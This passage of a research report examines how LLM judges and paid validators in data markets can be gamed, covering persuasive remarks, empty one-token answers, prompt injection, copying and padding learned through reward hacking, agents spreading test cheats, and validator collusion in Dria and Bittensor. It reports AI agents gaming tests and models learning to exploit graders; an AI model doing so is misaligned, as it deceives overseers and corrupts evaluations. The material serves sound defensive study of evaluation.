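A data operator would probably have to reverse MagicSchool's voting rule. MagicSchool wanted to spare its analysts false alarms and could tolerate missing a borderline case, but an operator who pays for every accepted item has to weigh the harm of bad data against the good work that a stricter rule would reject. If a judge fails a borderline item 60% of the time, a rule that requires five failures out of five rejects it 8% of the time, and a rule that requires only one rejects it 99% of the time.

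## Experiments with text written to win a high score

The error rates so far come mostly from text whose writers gained nothing from a high score. Paid contributors benefit from high scores, so they may choose their wording to suit the judge. Experimenters can isolate the effect of wording by rewriting a text so that it reads differently but its content is the same or worse. Any rise in the score is then an error.

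### Persuasive remarks in wrong solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether rhetoric can raise the score of a mathematics solution, even though it has no bearing on whether the solution is correct. They took up to 100 questions from each of six test sets and had GPT-4o write a solution to each with a deliberate mistake, such as an arithmetic slip or a faulty inference. People checked that each solution followed a coherent line of reasoning. Fourteen LLM judges from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive remark.

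The table covers seven kinds of remark, each tried with four judges on six test sets, for 24 cases per kind. Hwang and colleagues averaged the change only over cases in which the score rose, but the averages here also include the cases in which it fell.

| What the remark did | Cases in which the score rose | Average change, four judges | Average change, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed to consistency with earlier verdicts | 22 of 24 | +3.2% | +1.7% |
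| Stressed the writer's effort and hoped for fair treatment | 23 | +2.2% | +1.6% |
| Linked approval to the judge's role | 20 | +1.8% | about 0 |
| Cited an expert's approval | 18 | +1.5% | −1.0% |
| Flattered the judge | 16 | +0.4% | −1.1% |
| Claimed that most people agreed | 11 | −0.7% | −4.5% |
| Pleaded hardship | 7 | −1.0% | −1.8% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, only two of the seven strategies raised the average score, and a claim of majority support lowered it on every test set. A contributor who picked a strategy at random would probably get a lower score, but one who can see their scores could test the strategies and keep those that work. Larger judges were not reliably safer. The strategies worked more often on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than on the 8-billion-parameter version.

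These effects are small in points, since a 3.2% rise on a typical score of 3.5 is about 0.11. The choice of judge mattered ten times as much. Before any persuasion, GPT-3.5 gave the same flawed solutions an average of 4.15 and GPT-4o gave them 3.05. Still, 0.11 on a five-point scale is 0.22 on a ten-point scale, which increases a contributor's weight by 25% under the earlier softmax rule with a temperature of 0.1. The most effective pair of strategies raised one judge's scores by an average of 0.27 points, which would increase the weight by about 70%. Some of the increase in scores may be ordinary length bias, because the baseline was the solution with no remark, not one with a neutral remark of the same length.

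Persuasive remarks still had an effect when the judge compared two solutions instead of scoring one. Hwang and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 14B compare two sets of solutions to 100 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. Without persuasion, the first set won 36% of the comparisons, the second won 41%, and the rest were ties. When an appeal to consistency was added to the first set, it won 42% and the second won 40.5%. Almost all of the gain came from former ties, so the remarks mattered most where the judge had little other reason to prefer either solution.

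In a test with the same judge on one test set, adding a one-sentence warning to ignore persuasion weakened some strategies, including the appeal to consistency, but did little against appeals to effort or to the judge's role. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning tended to make persuasion more effective, because the judge often included the persuasive remark in its explanation.

A contributor can also raise a score by rewording the text, without appealing to the judge. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, used software to rephrase paper abstracts without changing the science. The strongest version raised acceptance ratings on a ten-point scale by 1.31 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. These gains are much larger than those from the persuasive remarks, and the judges were newer. The method didn't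 require knowing which model would do the reviewing. Under the same softmax rule, a gain of 1.31 multiplies a contributor's weight by 3.7.

Rewording a ten-page paper this way took about five minutes and $1. That is too expensive for an item that pays a few cents, but cheap for a long report competing for a prize. Gal also found the result hard to distinguish from ordinary editing, so an operator would have trouble enforcing a ban on it.

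### Answers with nothing in them

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that LLM judges could give high scores to irrelevant text. It used a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. The null model reached an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, all popular benchmarks with LLM judges. The AlpacaEval figure already included a correction for length, but the text exploited something other than length. The benchmarks included both comparisons and single scores, so both formats were vulnerable.

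Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that such tricks often work even when the judge has a reference answer and only has to check whether two answers match. They noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and was writing fewer than 30 tokens, usually a phrase that announces a solution without giving one, and the judge kept marking this correct. They then tested ten near-empty answers, including single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions.

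| Judge | Agreement with people on ordinary answers (kappa) | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained on 160,000 ordinary verdicts | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Same, plus 20,000 truncated answers marked wrong | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

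On ordinary answers, Qwen2.5 72B's judgments matched people's almost as well as GPT-4o's did, but it accepted two thirds of the empty answers. An operator who measured accuracy only on ordinary answers would have missed this problem.

The last row shows the retrained judge that Zhao and colleagues propose. They took 20,000 model answers, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them as incorrect and added them to the training data. None of the ten test inputs was among them. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on a benchmark of ordinary judging and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder one, so the added examples did little harm to accuracy. Most of the improvement had already come from training the model to judge at all. The main difficulty is collecting the 180,000 examples, which might not be possible for an operator with an unusual task.

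Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the answer and the reference, takes much less compute. It cut the rate at which Qwen2.5 72B accepted empty answers from 88% to zero on grade-school mathematics and from 79% to 3% on harder problems. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and a judge may need the question there to tell whether two differently worded answers match. Having the judge reason first and vote over five runs took several times the compute and was unreliable, lowering the acceptance rate from 67% to 51% for the 72B model but raising it from 13% to 40% for the 7B model.

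Newer judges generally do better, with one exception. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried 14 kinds of empty answer on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of the problems, and xVerify, a very small model made for checking answers, accepted each on at most 0.4%. Qwen3.6-35B also rejected nearly all of them, but it accepted one punctuation mark on 84.7% of the problems. Its average acceptance rate over the 14 kinds would be about 6%, which makes it look fairly safe even though a contributor needs only one kind that works.

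A program can reject blank or very short submissions before they reach the judge. But some of the tested patterns are whole sentences, and any length limit that caught them would also reject short correct answers.

### Instructions addressed to the judge

A submission can also contain instructions for the judge to give a particular score, which is called prompt injection. It works when the judge treats part of the submission as if the operator had written it.

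Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, ran the contest "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All", in which entrants wrote short essays for several LLM judges and earned points for making the judges disagree. Maloyan and Namiot (2025) report in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that nearly all effective entries contained explicit instructions about the score. The contest is good evidence that people who get feedback and a prize will find text that controls individual judges, and that different text works on different judges.

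The contest rewarded essays that split the judges, whereas paid contributors want every judge to score them highly. An essay that got a 9 from one judge and a 0 from another did well in the contest, but in a market it would average only 4.5, and an operator who audits submissions that split the judges would send it to a human reviewer. The contest also didn't reward essays for looking normal to a human reader.

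Maloyan and Namiot tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Their most effective method, an automated search that adjusts the text according to the judge's responses, succeeded 73.8% of the time against a small Gemma model and 72.3% against a larger one. They counted an attempt as successful if the score moved by at least two points or the verdict changed. As worded, this definition includes drops in score, so the figures may overstate how often a contributor would benefit.

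They recommend committees of different models. The benefit depends on how often a text that works on one judge also works on others, which was 50.5–62.6% of the time in their tests. Suppose a text controls one judge and has a 55% chance of controlling each of two others, independently. It then controls a majority vote 80% of the time. If all three judges must accept the text, it succeeds 30% of the time. But requiring unanimity also rejects more good work. If each judge independently accepts 96% of good items, all three accept only 88%. Under either rule, the operator pays for three verdicts per item.

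Maloyan and Namiot also recommend comparing texts over scoring each one separately, citing earlier work by Raina and colleagues that found comparison harder to manipulate. The results from Hwang and colleagues and the null model suggest that comparison can still be manipulated, even if doing so is harder. A more direct remedy would be to keep the operator's instructions and the contributor's text in separate channels. Maloyan and Namiot mention StruQ, a system that does this, but didn't test it. This approach needs a judge trained to respect the separation, and it doesn't prevent persuasion or padding, which don't depend on the judge following the contributor's instructions.

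### Gaming learned by training against a score

Reinforcement learning can find tricks that raise a score without anyone having to invent them. A model writes several answers to a question, a judge or a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the model writes whatever scores well. A contributor does the same by hand when they submit different kinds of text and keep writing the kinds that pay.

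*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats training a model, selecting among its outputs and editing its prompt as three ways of optimising the same score. A misleading instruction added to a prompt can do lasting damage because it affects every later answer, though the prompt's owner can read it and undo the change. But in a data market, the contributor owns the prompt, and the operator sees only its outputs.

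In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages in a library of documents and uses them to write an answer. LLM judges often score such answers without a reference answer, by checking whether the passages support them. Nagori trained models on measures of word overlap, which take little compute and stand in for the judge's criteria, rather than on the judge itself. The models learned to copy sentences from the passages, which fully support a copied sentence even if it doesn't answer the question.

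Training reduced accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, from 0.51 to an average of 0.21, counting only answers that the model stated itself. Across 12 retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). A reference-free judge would have rated the copied text as highly faithful.

Penalising bad format, a common defence, made the copying worse. Nagori trained models with and without a cleaning step, and with and without the format penalty, using six random seeds. The copy rate was 0.27 with cleaning alone and 0.99 with the format penalty. Penalising one symptom can leave copying as the easiest remaining way to score well, so operators who add a rule need to check how contributors respond.

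Copying seriously reduced accuracy when it replaced the answer. When a model answered first and then copied, the answer was usually still there, followed by unnecessary text. Models that only repeated the question in a marked place kept their accuracy.

Nagori also found that a popular judge, RAGAS Faithfulness, returned no score for 28–41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the original model's answers to the same questions. If an operator leaves the missing scores out of the average, a contributor's unscorable submissions don't lower it. Treating a missing score as a rejection would fix that but also reject 4–7% of ordinary answers, so having a person check the unscored answers may be fairer.

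*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) explains why training pushes models towards copying. According to its automatic checker, sentences that a model wrote itself lacked support 3.2 to 3.7 times as often as sentences it copied, so replacing a written sentence with a copied one tends to raise the score. Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour, another standard defence, made it write less. The paper proposes crediting supported sentences only if the model wrote them itself. With this rule, the model copied less and wrote more supported sentences.

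Two LLM judges that compared whole answers rated even the repaired model only about level with the untrained one. They did not prefer any of the other trained models to the untrained one, although training had raised the rewards of all of them. A contributor might also get around the rule by lightly rewording a copied sentence.

### Padding and selection

A judge that checks only whether an explanation includes enough evidence does not penalize unnecessary evidence. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models to explain a decision by naming the features that determined it. An exact program could compute the true quality of each explanation, but the training reward came from a more lenient check of whether the named features were sufficient. One explanation named eight features when three determined the outcome.

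By the end, the score from the lenient check was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations named more features but used slightly fewer words, so a word limit would not have caught the padding. An operator could reward explanations for containing less of whatever contributors are inflating, such as the number of facts cited, but would first have to identify it.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested selection without any training by generating N candidates and keeping the one that a learned verifier scored highest. True quality improved up to about N = 512 and then fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, while the verifier's score kept rising. When selection instead used a check that ran the candidates, quality rose steadily to 0.83. Under the earlier calculation, which assumed normally distributed errors, more candidates always bring some improvement, so this verifier's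 errors must have been more harmful than the calculation assumed.

Few contributors would search through 2,048 candidates for a single item, since at the earlier price of 0.02 per candidate this would cost about 41, against a fee of 1. But a contributor who finds a template or style that scores well can reuse it, which spreads the cost of the search over every later submission.

### Which weakness training finds first

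Testing a judge for weaknesses doesn't show which one a contributor or a model will exploit. Lyu and colleagues propose predicting this with "exposure", the rate at which a model already produces a pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. If a model writes one empty phrase in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, 256 answers yield about 3.1 undeserved rewards. A phrase that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the model writes in only 1% of answers yields about 2.3, so the model should learn to exploit the first phrase sooner during training.

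A small model was trained on mathematics problems in 36 runs with seven judges, each of which saw a reference answer. In 12 of these runs, the model adopted an empty pattern. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. Later in a run, a pattern that the judge accepted more often sometimes replaced the first.

The more accurate of two related judges was also easier to exploit. It was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the other, but it accepted two of the empty patterns on more than 60% of problems. Models exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate judge in one of three.

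All of the gaming occurred on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, an accepted answer gets the weight

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

This is 1.87 at q = 0.2, which is typical of the hard problems, and 0.70 at q = 0.64, which is typical of the easy ones. An undeserved reward therefore has about 2.7 times as much effect on the model when real success is rare. Similarly, a trick that sometimes works is worth more to contributors, compared with honest work, when honest work often fails.

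When Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, the gaming continued. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but this did not change which pattern won out. In the two runs where they blocked the winning pattern, another replaced it after a delay of only 10 or 20 training steps out of 300. A blocklist is easy to set up, but the operator has to keep adding to it.

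The small model produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and gaming appeared only after Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns in its earlier training data. This suggests that a small model is unlikely to discover the patterns by accident in a short run, but paid contributors can read about a judge's weaknesses and exploit them deliberately. The risk from contributors therefore depends more on how often the judge accepts a trick than on how often a model would find it by chance.

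### Training that improved the work

Optimising against a judge doesn't always lead to gaming. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used about a hundred labels to adjust a reference-free judge so that its stated probability of a correct answer better matched the real one. It then used the judge to train a model. Overall, this worked as well as training on the answer key, for which an operator would need thousands of answers.

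On the 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed, the judge still helped, but less than the answer key did. It also became overconfident, giving the model's answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct when 17% were. An operator who pays for difficult work would need new labels for difficult items and would need to repeat the check as contributors adapt.

Rewriting the judge's instructions helped less. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on agents that revise themselves, describes six rounds of refining a judge. Changing the content of the rubric in rounds two to five didn't help, and the only gain came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output. In response, the team put fixed program checks before the judge, starting with those that use the fewest resources, so that failing any check stops a change regardless of the judge's verdict. Such checks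 can't recognise a good essay, but they can measure how much of a submission is copied word for word, which would have exposed a copy rate of 0.99 immediately.

### How one trick spreads

Contributors can also learn to cheat from each other's submissions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on six leading models. Visible tests, rather than an LLM judge, checked the agents' work. When told that work passing the tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had anyone to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

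Rejecting the cheat did little to deter agents. Most copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Seeing a cheat accepted also affected later tasks. Among agents who had seen one, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents who had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

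An operator who publishes submissions with their scores may therefore be spreading tricks that work, and publishing the rejected ones may not be much safer. Keeping submissions private slows the spread of these tricks, but then honest contributors can't learn from good examples and outsiders can't check whether the validator scored fairly.

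## Code audits and simulations of networks that also pay validators

The experiments described so far assume that whoever runs the LLM judge reports its scores faithfully. That is reasonable when a company runs its own judge. But an open network, where strangers trade work for tokens, has nobody everyone trusts to decide who gets paid, so it pays several validators to score the same work and combines their scores.

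A paid validator has its own reasons to misreport scores, and it can do so without fooling a language model or even running one. Running a model costs money, so a validator can save money by making up a score or copying one. The network usually can't compare scores with the truth, so it pays validators for agreeing with each other, and a validator may then report the score it expects others to give. A validator that secretly owns a contributor's account also gains by scoring that account highly.

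### How Dria's contracts paid validators

Dria's LLM oracle is a set of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) that let other programs request text from language models. In a public review on the website CodeHawks in October 2024, programmers competed to find security flaws in the contracts for a prize pool of 21,000 USDC (about $21,000).

Each request sets the number of answers and validators. Contributors, which Dria calls generators, send the answers, and each validator scores every answer. After the last validator reports, the contract calculates the mean and standard deviation of each answer's scores. It pays a fee to every validator whose score is within one standard deviation of the mean, and averages only those validators' scores to get the answer's final score.

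This rule penalises some honest validators. Suppose three honest validators score an answer 6, 6 and 7, for an average of 6.33. The standard deviation is 0.47, so the accepted range runs from 5.86 to 6.80. The 7 falls outside it, so the final score is 6.00 and the validator who gave the 7 earns nothing. Unless validators split evenly between two scores, any disagreement leaves at least one of them unpaid. This gives them a reason to settle on the same score, regardless of the answer's quality.

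### Two accomplices against three honest validators

The contract set no upper limit on scores. In a test in CodeHawks' *Unrestricted validation score range for validators in `LLMOracleCoordinator::validate`*, three validators scored an answer 100, 120 and 120, and two scored it 0.8 and 0.4. The contract paid only the first three. A dishonest majority can defeat almost any rule, but this contract's rule could also fail against a minority.

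Suppose two accomplices join the three honest validators, one scoring the answer 30 and the other 100. In theory, the 100 falls outside the range and earns no fee, but it widens the range enough to include the 30. The remaining scores of 6, 6, 7 and 30 average 12.25. This attack would fail in the actual contract because the lower end of the range is below zero. The contract uses unsigned integers, which can't be negative, so the calculation would abort. Replacing the 100 with 50 avoids this problem and gives the same 12.25 average.

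| Scores | Accepted range | Scores kept | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 7 | 5.86 to 6.80 | 6, 6 | 6.00 |
| 6, 6, 7, 30, 100 | −6.5 to 66.1 | 6, 6, 7, 30 | 12.25 on paper, but the contract aborts |
| 6, 6, 7, 30, 50 | 2.1 to 37.5 | 6, 6, 7, 30 | 12.25 |
| 6, 6, 7, 10, 10 | 5.97 to 9.63 | 6, 6, 7 | 6.33 |
| 6, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 5.98 to 9.22 | 6, 6, 7, 9 | 7.00 |

The proposed fix was a maximum score. With a cap of 10, if both accomplices give the maximum, their scores fall outside the range and the result returns to 6.33. If they give 9 and 10 instead, the same trick works on a smaller scale and the result is 7.00. That is one point more than the honest validators would have produced alone, enough to raise a contributor's pay sharply under a steep payout rule.

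CodeHawks' *Validator Score Manipulation Enables Response Selection Control* describes using an extreme score to choose which answer wins. Its writer rated the impact and likelihood as high, partly because one validator account would be enough. One account is not enough when there are three or more validators, because a lone extreme score then always falls outside the range. A large enough score also makes the calculation abort, so one validator could stall a task but not choose the winning answer. The writer proposed capping scores and keeping them sealed.

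### Waiting, and holding both roles

Validators could also see earlier scores on the blockchain before submitting their own. CodeHawks' *Validation Scoring System Can Be Gamed by Malicious Validators* points out that the last validator could calculate a score that guaranteed payment. The simplest choice was the average of the earlier scores, which doesn't move the mean and so has a deviation of zero. The contract set no deadline, so the only risk in waiting was that someone else would take the last place.

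The proposed fix is called commit-reveal. Each validator first publishes a hash of its score, which others can't reverse but can use to check the score later. Once all the hashes are in, the validators reveal their scores. The hash also has to include a random number. Otherwise, if scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, anyone could compute all 11 possible hashes and see which one matches. Commit-reveal doesn't stop validators who agree on their scores beforehand.

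CodeHawks' *Malicious Validators Can Manipulate The Results* describes one person who registers a generator and five validators, then scores their own answer at 90 to 95 and two rival answers at 30 to 35. The contract had no penalty for false scores, and the owner could withdraw the stake at any time. The report says all five validators would be paid, but the scores of 90 and 95 fall outside the accepted range in its example. All five would have been paid if they had given identical scores.

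The suggested remedies were to confiscate validators' stake for bad scoring, lock that stake for a minimum period, and give more weight to validators with a good record. These help only if the network can detect false scores. When one person controls all five validators on a task, their scores all match and their records look excellent.

The contest's judge accepted all four reports as valid, rated each one medium, and filed them all under the label "Unbounded score values". A cap on scores would fix the flaw that label describes, but it would not stop waiting or the use of multiple accounts. The published findings contain no reply from Dria. They show that the code had these weaknesses when reviewers examined it, but not that anyone used them to take money.

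### The "Proof of Quality" simulations

A median is harder to manipulate than Dria's average. If two accomplices give scores of 30 and 50 and the other three validators give 6, 6 and 7, the median is 7, and it stays at 7 however high the accomplices score. Three accomplices out of five could set it to any value. If one person owns a fifth of a large pool of validator accounts and the network draws five at random, that person has a 26% chance of getting at least two of the five places, but only a 6% chance of getting the three needed to control the median.

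*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rules by simulation. In the paper's design, a contributor's model answers a request, and three validators drawn from a pool of five score the answer from 0 to 10. The network combines their scores into a consensus score. Contributors earn more for a high consensus score, validators earn more for scoring close to it, and both earn less if their own model is slow.

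Five small open models each answered 200 questions and summarised 200 news articles, producing 2,000 outputs. The validators were small models that compared each output with a reference answer, so they were much simpler than LLM judges. Tian and colleagues measured the true quality of an output by how many words it shared with the reference.

Averaging the validators' scores tracked true quality less closely than taking their median, even when every validator was honest. One validator's scores had a correlation of −0.49 with true quality, so it tended to score worse answers higher. The average of all five validators' scores had a correlation of 0.58, while the median reached 0.75, about as high as the best single validator. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores before averaging, reached 0.73.

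Validators earned little extra for accuracy. The best validator earned an average of 0.91 per job, while one whose scores had a 0.39 correlation with true quality earned 0.89. The validator with the negative correlation earned 0.50, but it was also the slowest. Contributors also had an incentive to cut quality. The smallest model earned 92% as much as the best one, although the measured quality of its answers was only 38% as high.

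Tian and colleagues then made some validators dishonest in four ways. Some added random noise to their scores, some raised every score by a fixed amount, and some lowered every score by a fixed amount. The fourth kind was usually honest but occasionally changed a score by a larger amount in a random direction. The table shows how much contributors' average pay changed when 80% of the validators were dishonest.

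| Behaviour | Mean | Median | Mean weighted by trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Lowering scores | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raising scores | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The trimmed mean gave the same results as the median, because dropping the highest and lowest of three scores leaves only the middle one. The small changes in the first two rows are averages, so overpaid and underpaid jobs can cancel out.

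The median did worse than the mean when dishonest validators all raised or all lowered their scores. With four dishonest validators in a pool of five, any three the network draws include at least two dishonest ones, so the middle score usually comes from one of them. The mean still gives the honest score some weight. A median therefore protects a network only while most validators on a job are honest.

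The trust weights hardly helped because of how they are calculated. After each job, the network multiplies a validator's weight by 1 + λ(0.5 − d), where d is the distance of its score from the consensus as a share of the ten-point scale and λ sets the speed of change. A validator therefore loses trust only if its score is more than five points from the consensus. One that is always three points off gains trust on every job, and nearly all validators eventually reach the maximum weight. The consensus also includes the dishonest scores.

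These simulations don't cover the accomplices in the Dria example, because each dishonest validator treated all contributors alike. Under softmax pay, raising or lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the shares, but favouring one contributor does.

The median also can't correct a quality measure that most validators get wrong, as Tian and colleagues point out in a follow-up. Live networks seldom have reference answers, so Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PoQ-Judge*, trained small judges to work without them. The best judge's scores had a correlation with measured quality of 0.83 on questions but only 0.20 on summaries. They attribute the low correlation on summaries mostly to the word-overlap measure of quality, which suits short answers better. The standard used to test these systems is therefore weak for open-ended text.

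### Fining validators who disagree

Some networks add the penalty that Dria lacked. In *PolyLink* (2025), a design for a network that runs language models, a validator loses part of its stake if its score is too far from the median. This discourages wild scores, but it also punishes a validator that is right when the others are wrong. If four validators miss an invented fact and score a text 8, and a fifth notices it and scores the text 2, the fifth loses stake. This could happen often, because LLM judges often share mistakes. A validator could avoid the risk by using the same model as everyone else.

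*Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes stakes and sealed scores for testing models. Its design explicitly assumes that validators will treat the honest score as a focal point, the answer each expects the others to choose. The paper acknowledges that focal points alone don't make honesty an equilibrium.

### Votes weighted by stake on Bittensor

A median that counts each account equally is easy to manipulate by opening more accounts. Bittensor counts each validator's vote in proportion to its stake, so a validator that splits its stake among ten accounts gains no voting power. According to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, the network finds the highest weight for each miner that validators with at least half of the stake support, then lowers any higher weight to that level.

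Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner weights of 2%, 3% and 20%. Validators with 60% of the stake support a weight of at least 3%, but only the third validator, with 25%, supports 20%. The network therefore cuts the 20% to 3%. The miner's stake-weighted average falls from 6.85% to 2.6%, and the third validator loses some of its pay. If the second validator also gave the miner 20%, validators with 60% of the stake would support that weight, so the network would accept it and the miner's average would be 12.8%.

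When honest validators disagree about scores, a dishonest minority can gain stake more easily. In Bittensor's simulations, honest validators hold 60% of the stake, and the dishonest group gives itself whatever weights it likes. If honest scores don't vary, the honest validators keep their 60% of the stake as long as they produce at least 60% of the useful work. If scores typically vary by 40% of their average, they must produce at least 73% of the work to keep it. A dishonest group with 40% of the stake and 30% of the useful work could then gain a majority over time. Bittensor says that scores on its markets usually vary by 20% to 40%.

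The protection thus depends on who holds the stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined 64 Bittensor markets using data up to February 2025. In more than half of them, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. Most wallets belonged to miners, who don't vote, but even among validators, the richest 1% of wallets held 66% of the stake in the median market. A few owners could therefore control the scores in many markets, though the study doesn't show that any did. Bittensor changed how it values its markets just after the period studied, so the figures may be out of date.

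### Copying other validators' scores

Bittensor publishes validators' weights, so a validator can copy them without evaluating any miners. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large copiers calculated the stake-weighted median of the published weights and matched it almost exactly. Honest validators differ a little from the median, and none earned as much per token of stake as these copiers. The guide is evidence that copying happens on a live network, but it doesn't give the number of copiers.

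Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains that, as a defence, the network encrypts each validator's new weights so that nobody, including the validator, can read them until they open automatically at a set time. In earlier versions, validators had to reveal their own weights, so they could wait to see what others had submitted and keep theirs hidden if revealing them would hurt their standing.

Copiers can still use old weights, so hiding the new ones helps only if miners' rankings change in the meantime. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), by Opentensor, the organisation then developing the network, tested this with about two days of real data from 30 markets. It added a simulated copier with 5% of the stake and hid the weights for up to about a day. A long enough delay brought the copier's return below that of the median validator on 20 of the markets, but no tested delay did so on the other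 ten.

Copying remained worthwhile even on those 20 markets. The copier could instead hand its stake to an honest validator, who would keep 18% of the earnings by default, so copying is the better choice if it returns more than 82% of what an honest validator earns. Copying exceeded that threshold on all 30 markets. On five of the markets where hiding worked quickly, the copier still made about 95% of the median return without evaluating anyone.

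Validators in a data market may find it easy to copy earlier scores. A contributor who runs the same model every day will tend to get similar scores, so last week's ranking may be nearly as good as today's. Scores for individual submissions are harder to copy, because a new text has no earlier score. But if most texts deserve about a 7, a validator who always answers 7 will often be close enough to be paid.

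Opentensor also tried to make copying less profitable by changing how fast validators' rewards respond to new scores. *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) simulated a copier that was five rounds behind when one miner suddenly improved. When the improvement was large, Opentensor's adjustment reduced the copier's share of rewards from 0.0071 to 0.0053, a 25% cut (the paper reports 33%). When the improvement was small, the adjustment reduced the share by only 6% at first, and from about the eighth round the copier earned more than it would have without the adjustment.

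Opentensor recommends hidden weights mainly for work whose quality eventually becomes known, such as weather forecasts. For work whose quality is never revealed, such as summaries, it proposes peer prediction. It also suggests planting test items for validators and penalizing failures more heavily the rarer the tests are, but it leaves this idea for future work.

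## A 2026 contest in which one model graded thousands of agent-written reports

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, held a public contest from 15 July to 2 August 2026 in which an LLM judge awarded the points. Participants used coding agents (language models that write and run programs) to test claims in papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) gives Hugging Face's own count of 1,221 participants, 6,816 submissions and 2,226 papers.

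Each submission was a "logbook", a public record of one participant's experiments on one paper. Logbooks aren't training data, and they are probably easier to judge because they contain code and results that a reader can inspect. A claim in a paper is also usually either true or false, while a training dialogue can be good in many ways. But Hugging Face, like the operator of a data market, received far more machine-written text than its staff could read.

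### Points and prizes

The contest listed several claims for each paper, typically five or six. According to the organisers' page (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, 2026), the judge gave a separate verdict on each claim. A full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a "toy" test (one at a much reduced scale) earned one, and anything else earned nothing. Participants were ranked by their total points across all claims and papers. Each participant could have only one logbook scored per paper but could keep revising it until the deadline.

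The organisers asked for one page per claim "when possible", so reports that didn't follow this layout could still earn points. They expected a substantive experiment wherever feasible. Participants could replace an expensive commercial model with a comparable open one and still earn full points if they documented the change.

The prizes for first and second place were $2,000 and $1,000 in computing credit. The best human-guided reproduction and the best falsification earned $500 each, and users of alphaXiv's own agent software competed for another $500. According to ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the first 750 people to join and apply could also get $20 of credit each. Because the prizes were so small, many participants probably had other motives, such as curiosity or reputation. A market that pays for every item would give contributors more reason to game the judge.

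The organisers promised to check the winners' logbooks themselves and not to award prizes on points alone. Auditing only the winners saves a lot of work, but the leader alone had 1,941 judged claims, which would take 324 hours to check at ten minutes each. A random sample of 30 would be more practical. If a tenth of the leader's verdicts were wrong, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one wrong verdict.

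### Why the leader wrote 363 logbooks

A recount posted on Hugging Face rebuilt the leaderboard from the contest's public files and gives these figures for the top two participants:

| | Leader | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Judged logbooks | 363 | 352 |
| Claims verified | 1,770 | 1,614 |
| Claims falsified | 160 | 267 |
| Toy tests | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 8 | 18 |
| Points, out of the maximum for those claims | 3,863 of 3,882 | 3,805 of 3,884 |

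The leader averaged 19 logbooks a day, or one every 75 minutes around the clock, because the scoring rule favored covering new papers over improving existing logbooks. Perfecting every existing logbook would have added 19 points, while two new papers with five claims each were worth up to 20. The rule gave no extra credit for a more thorough test once a claim had its two points, or for testing a claim that nobody else had tested.

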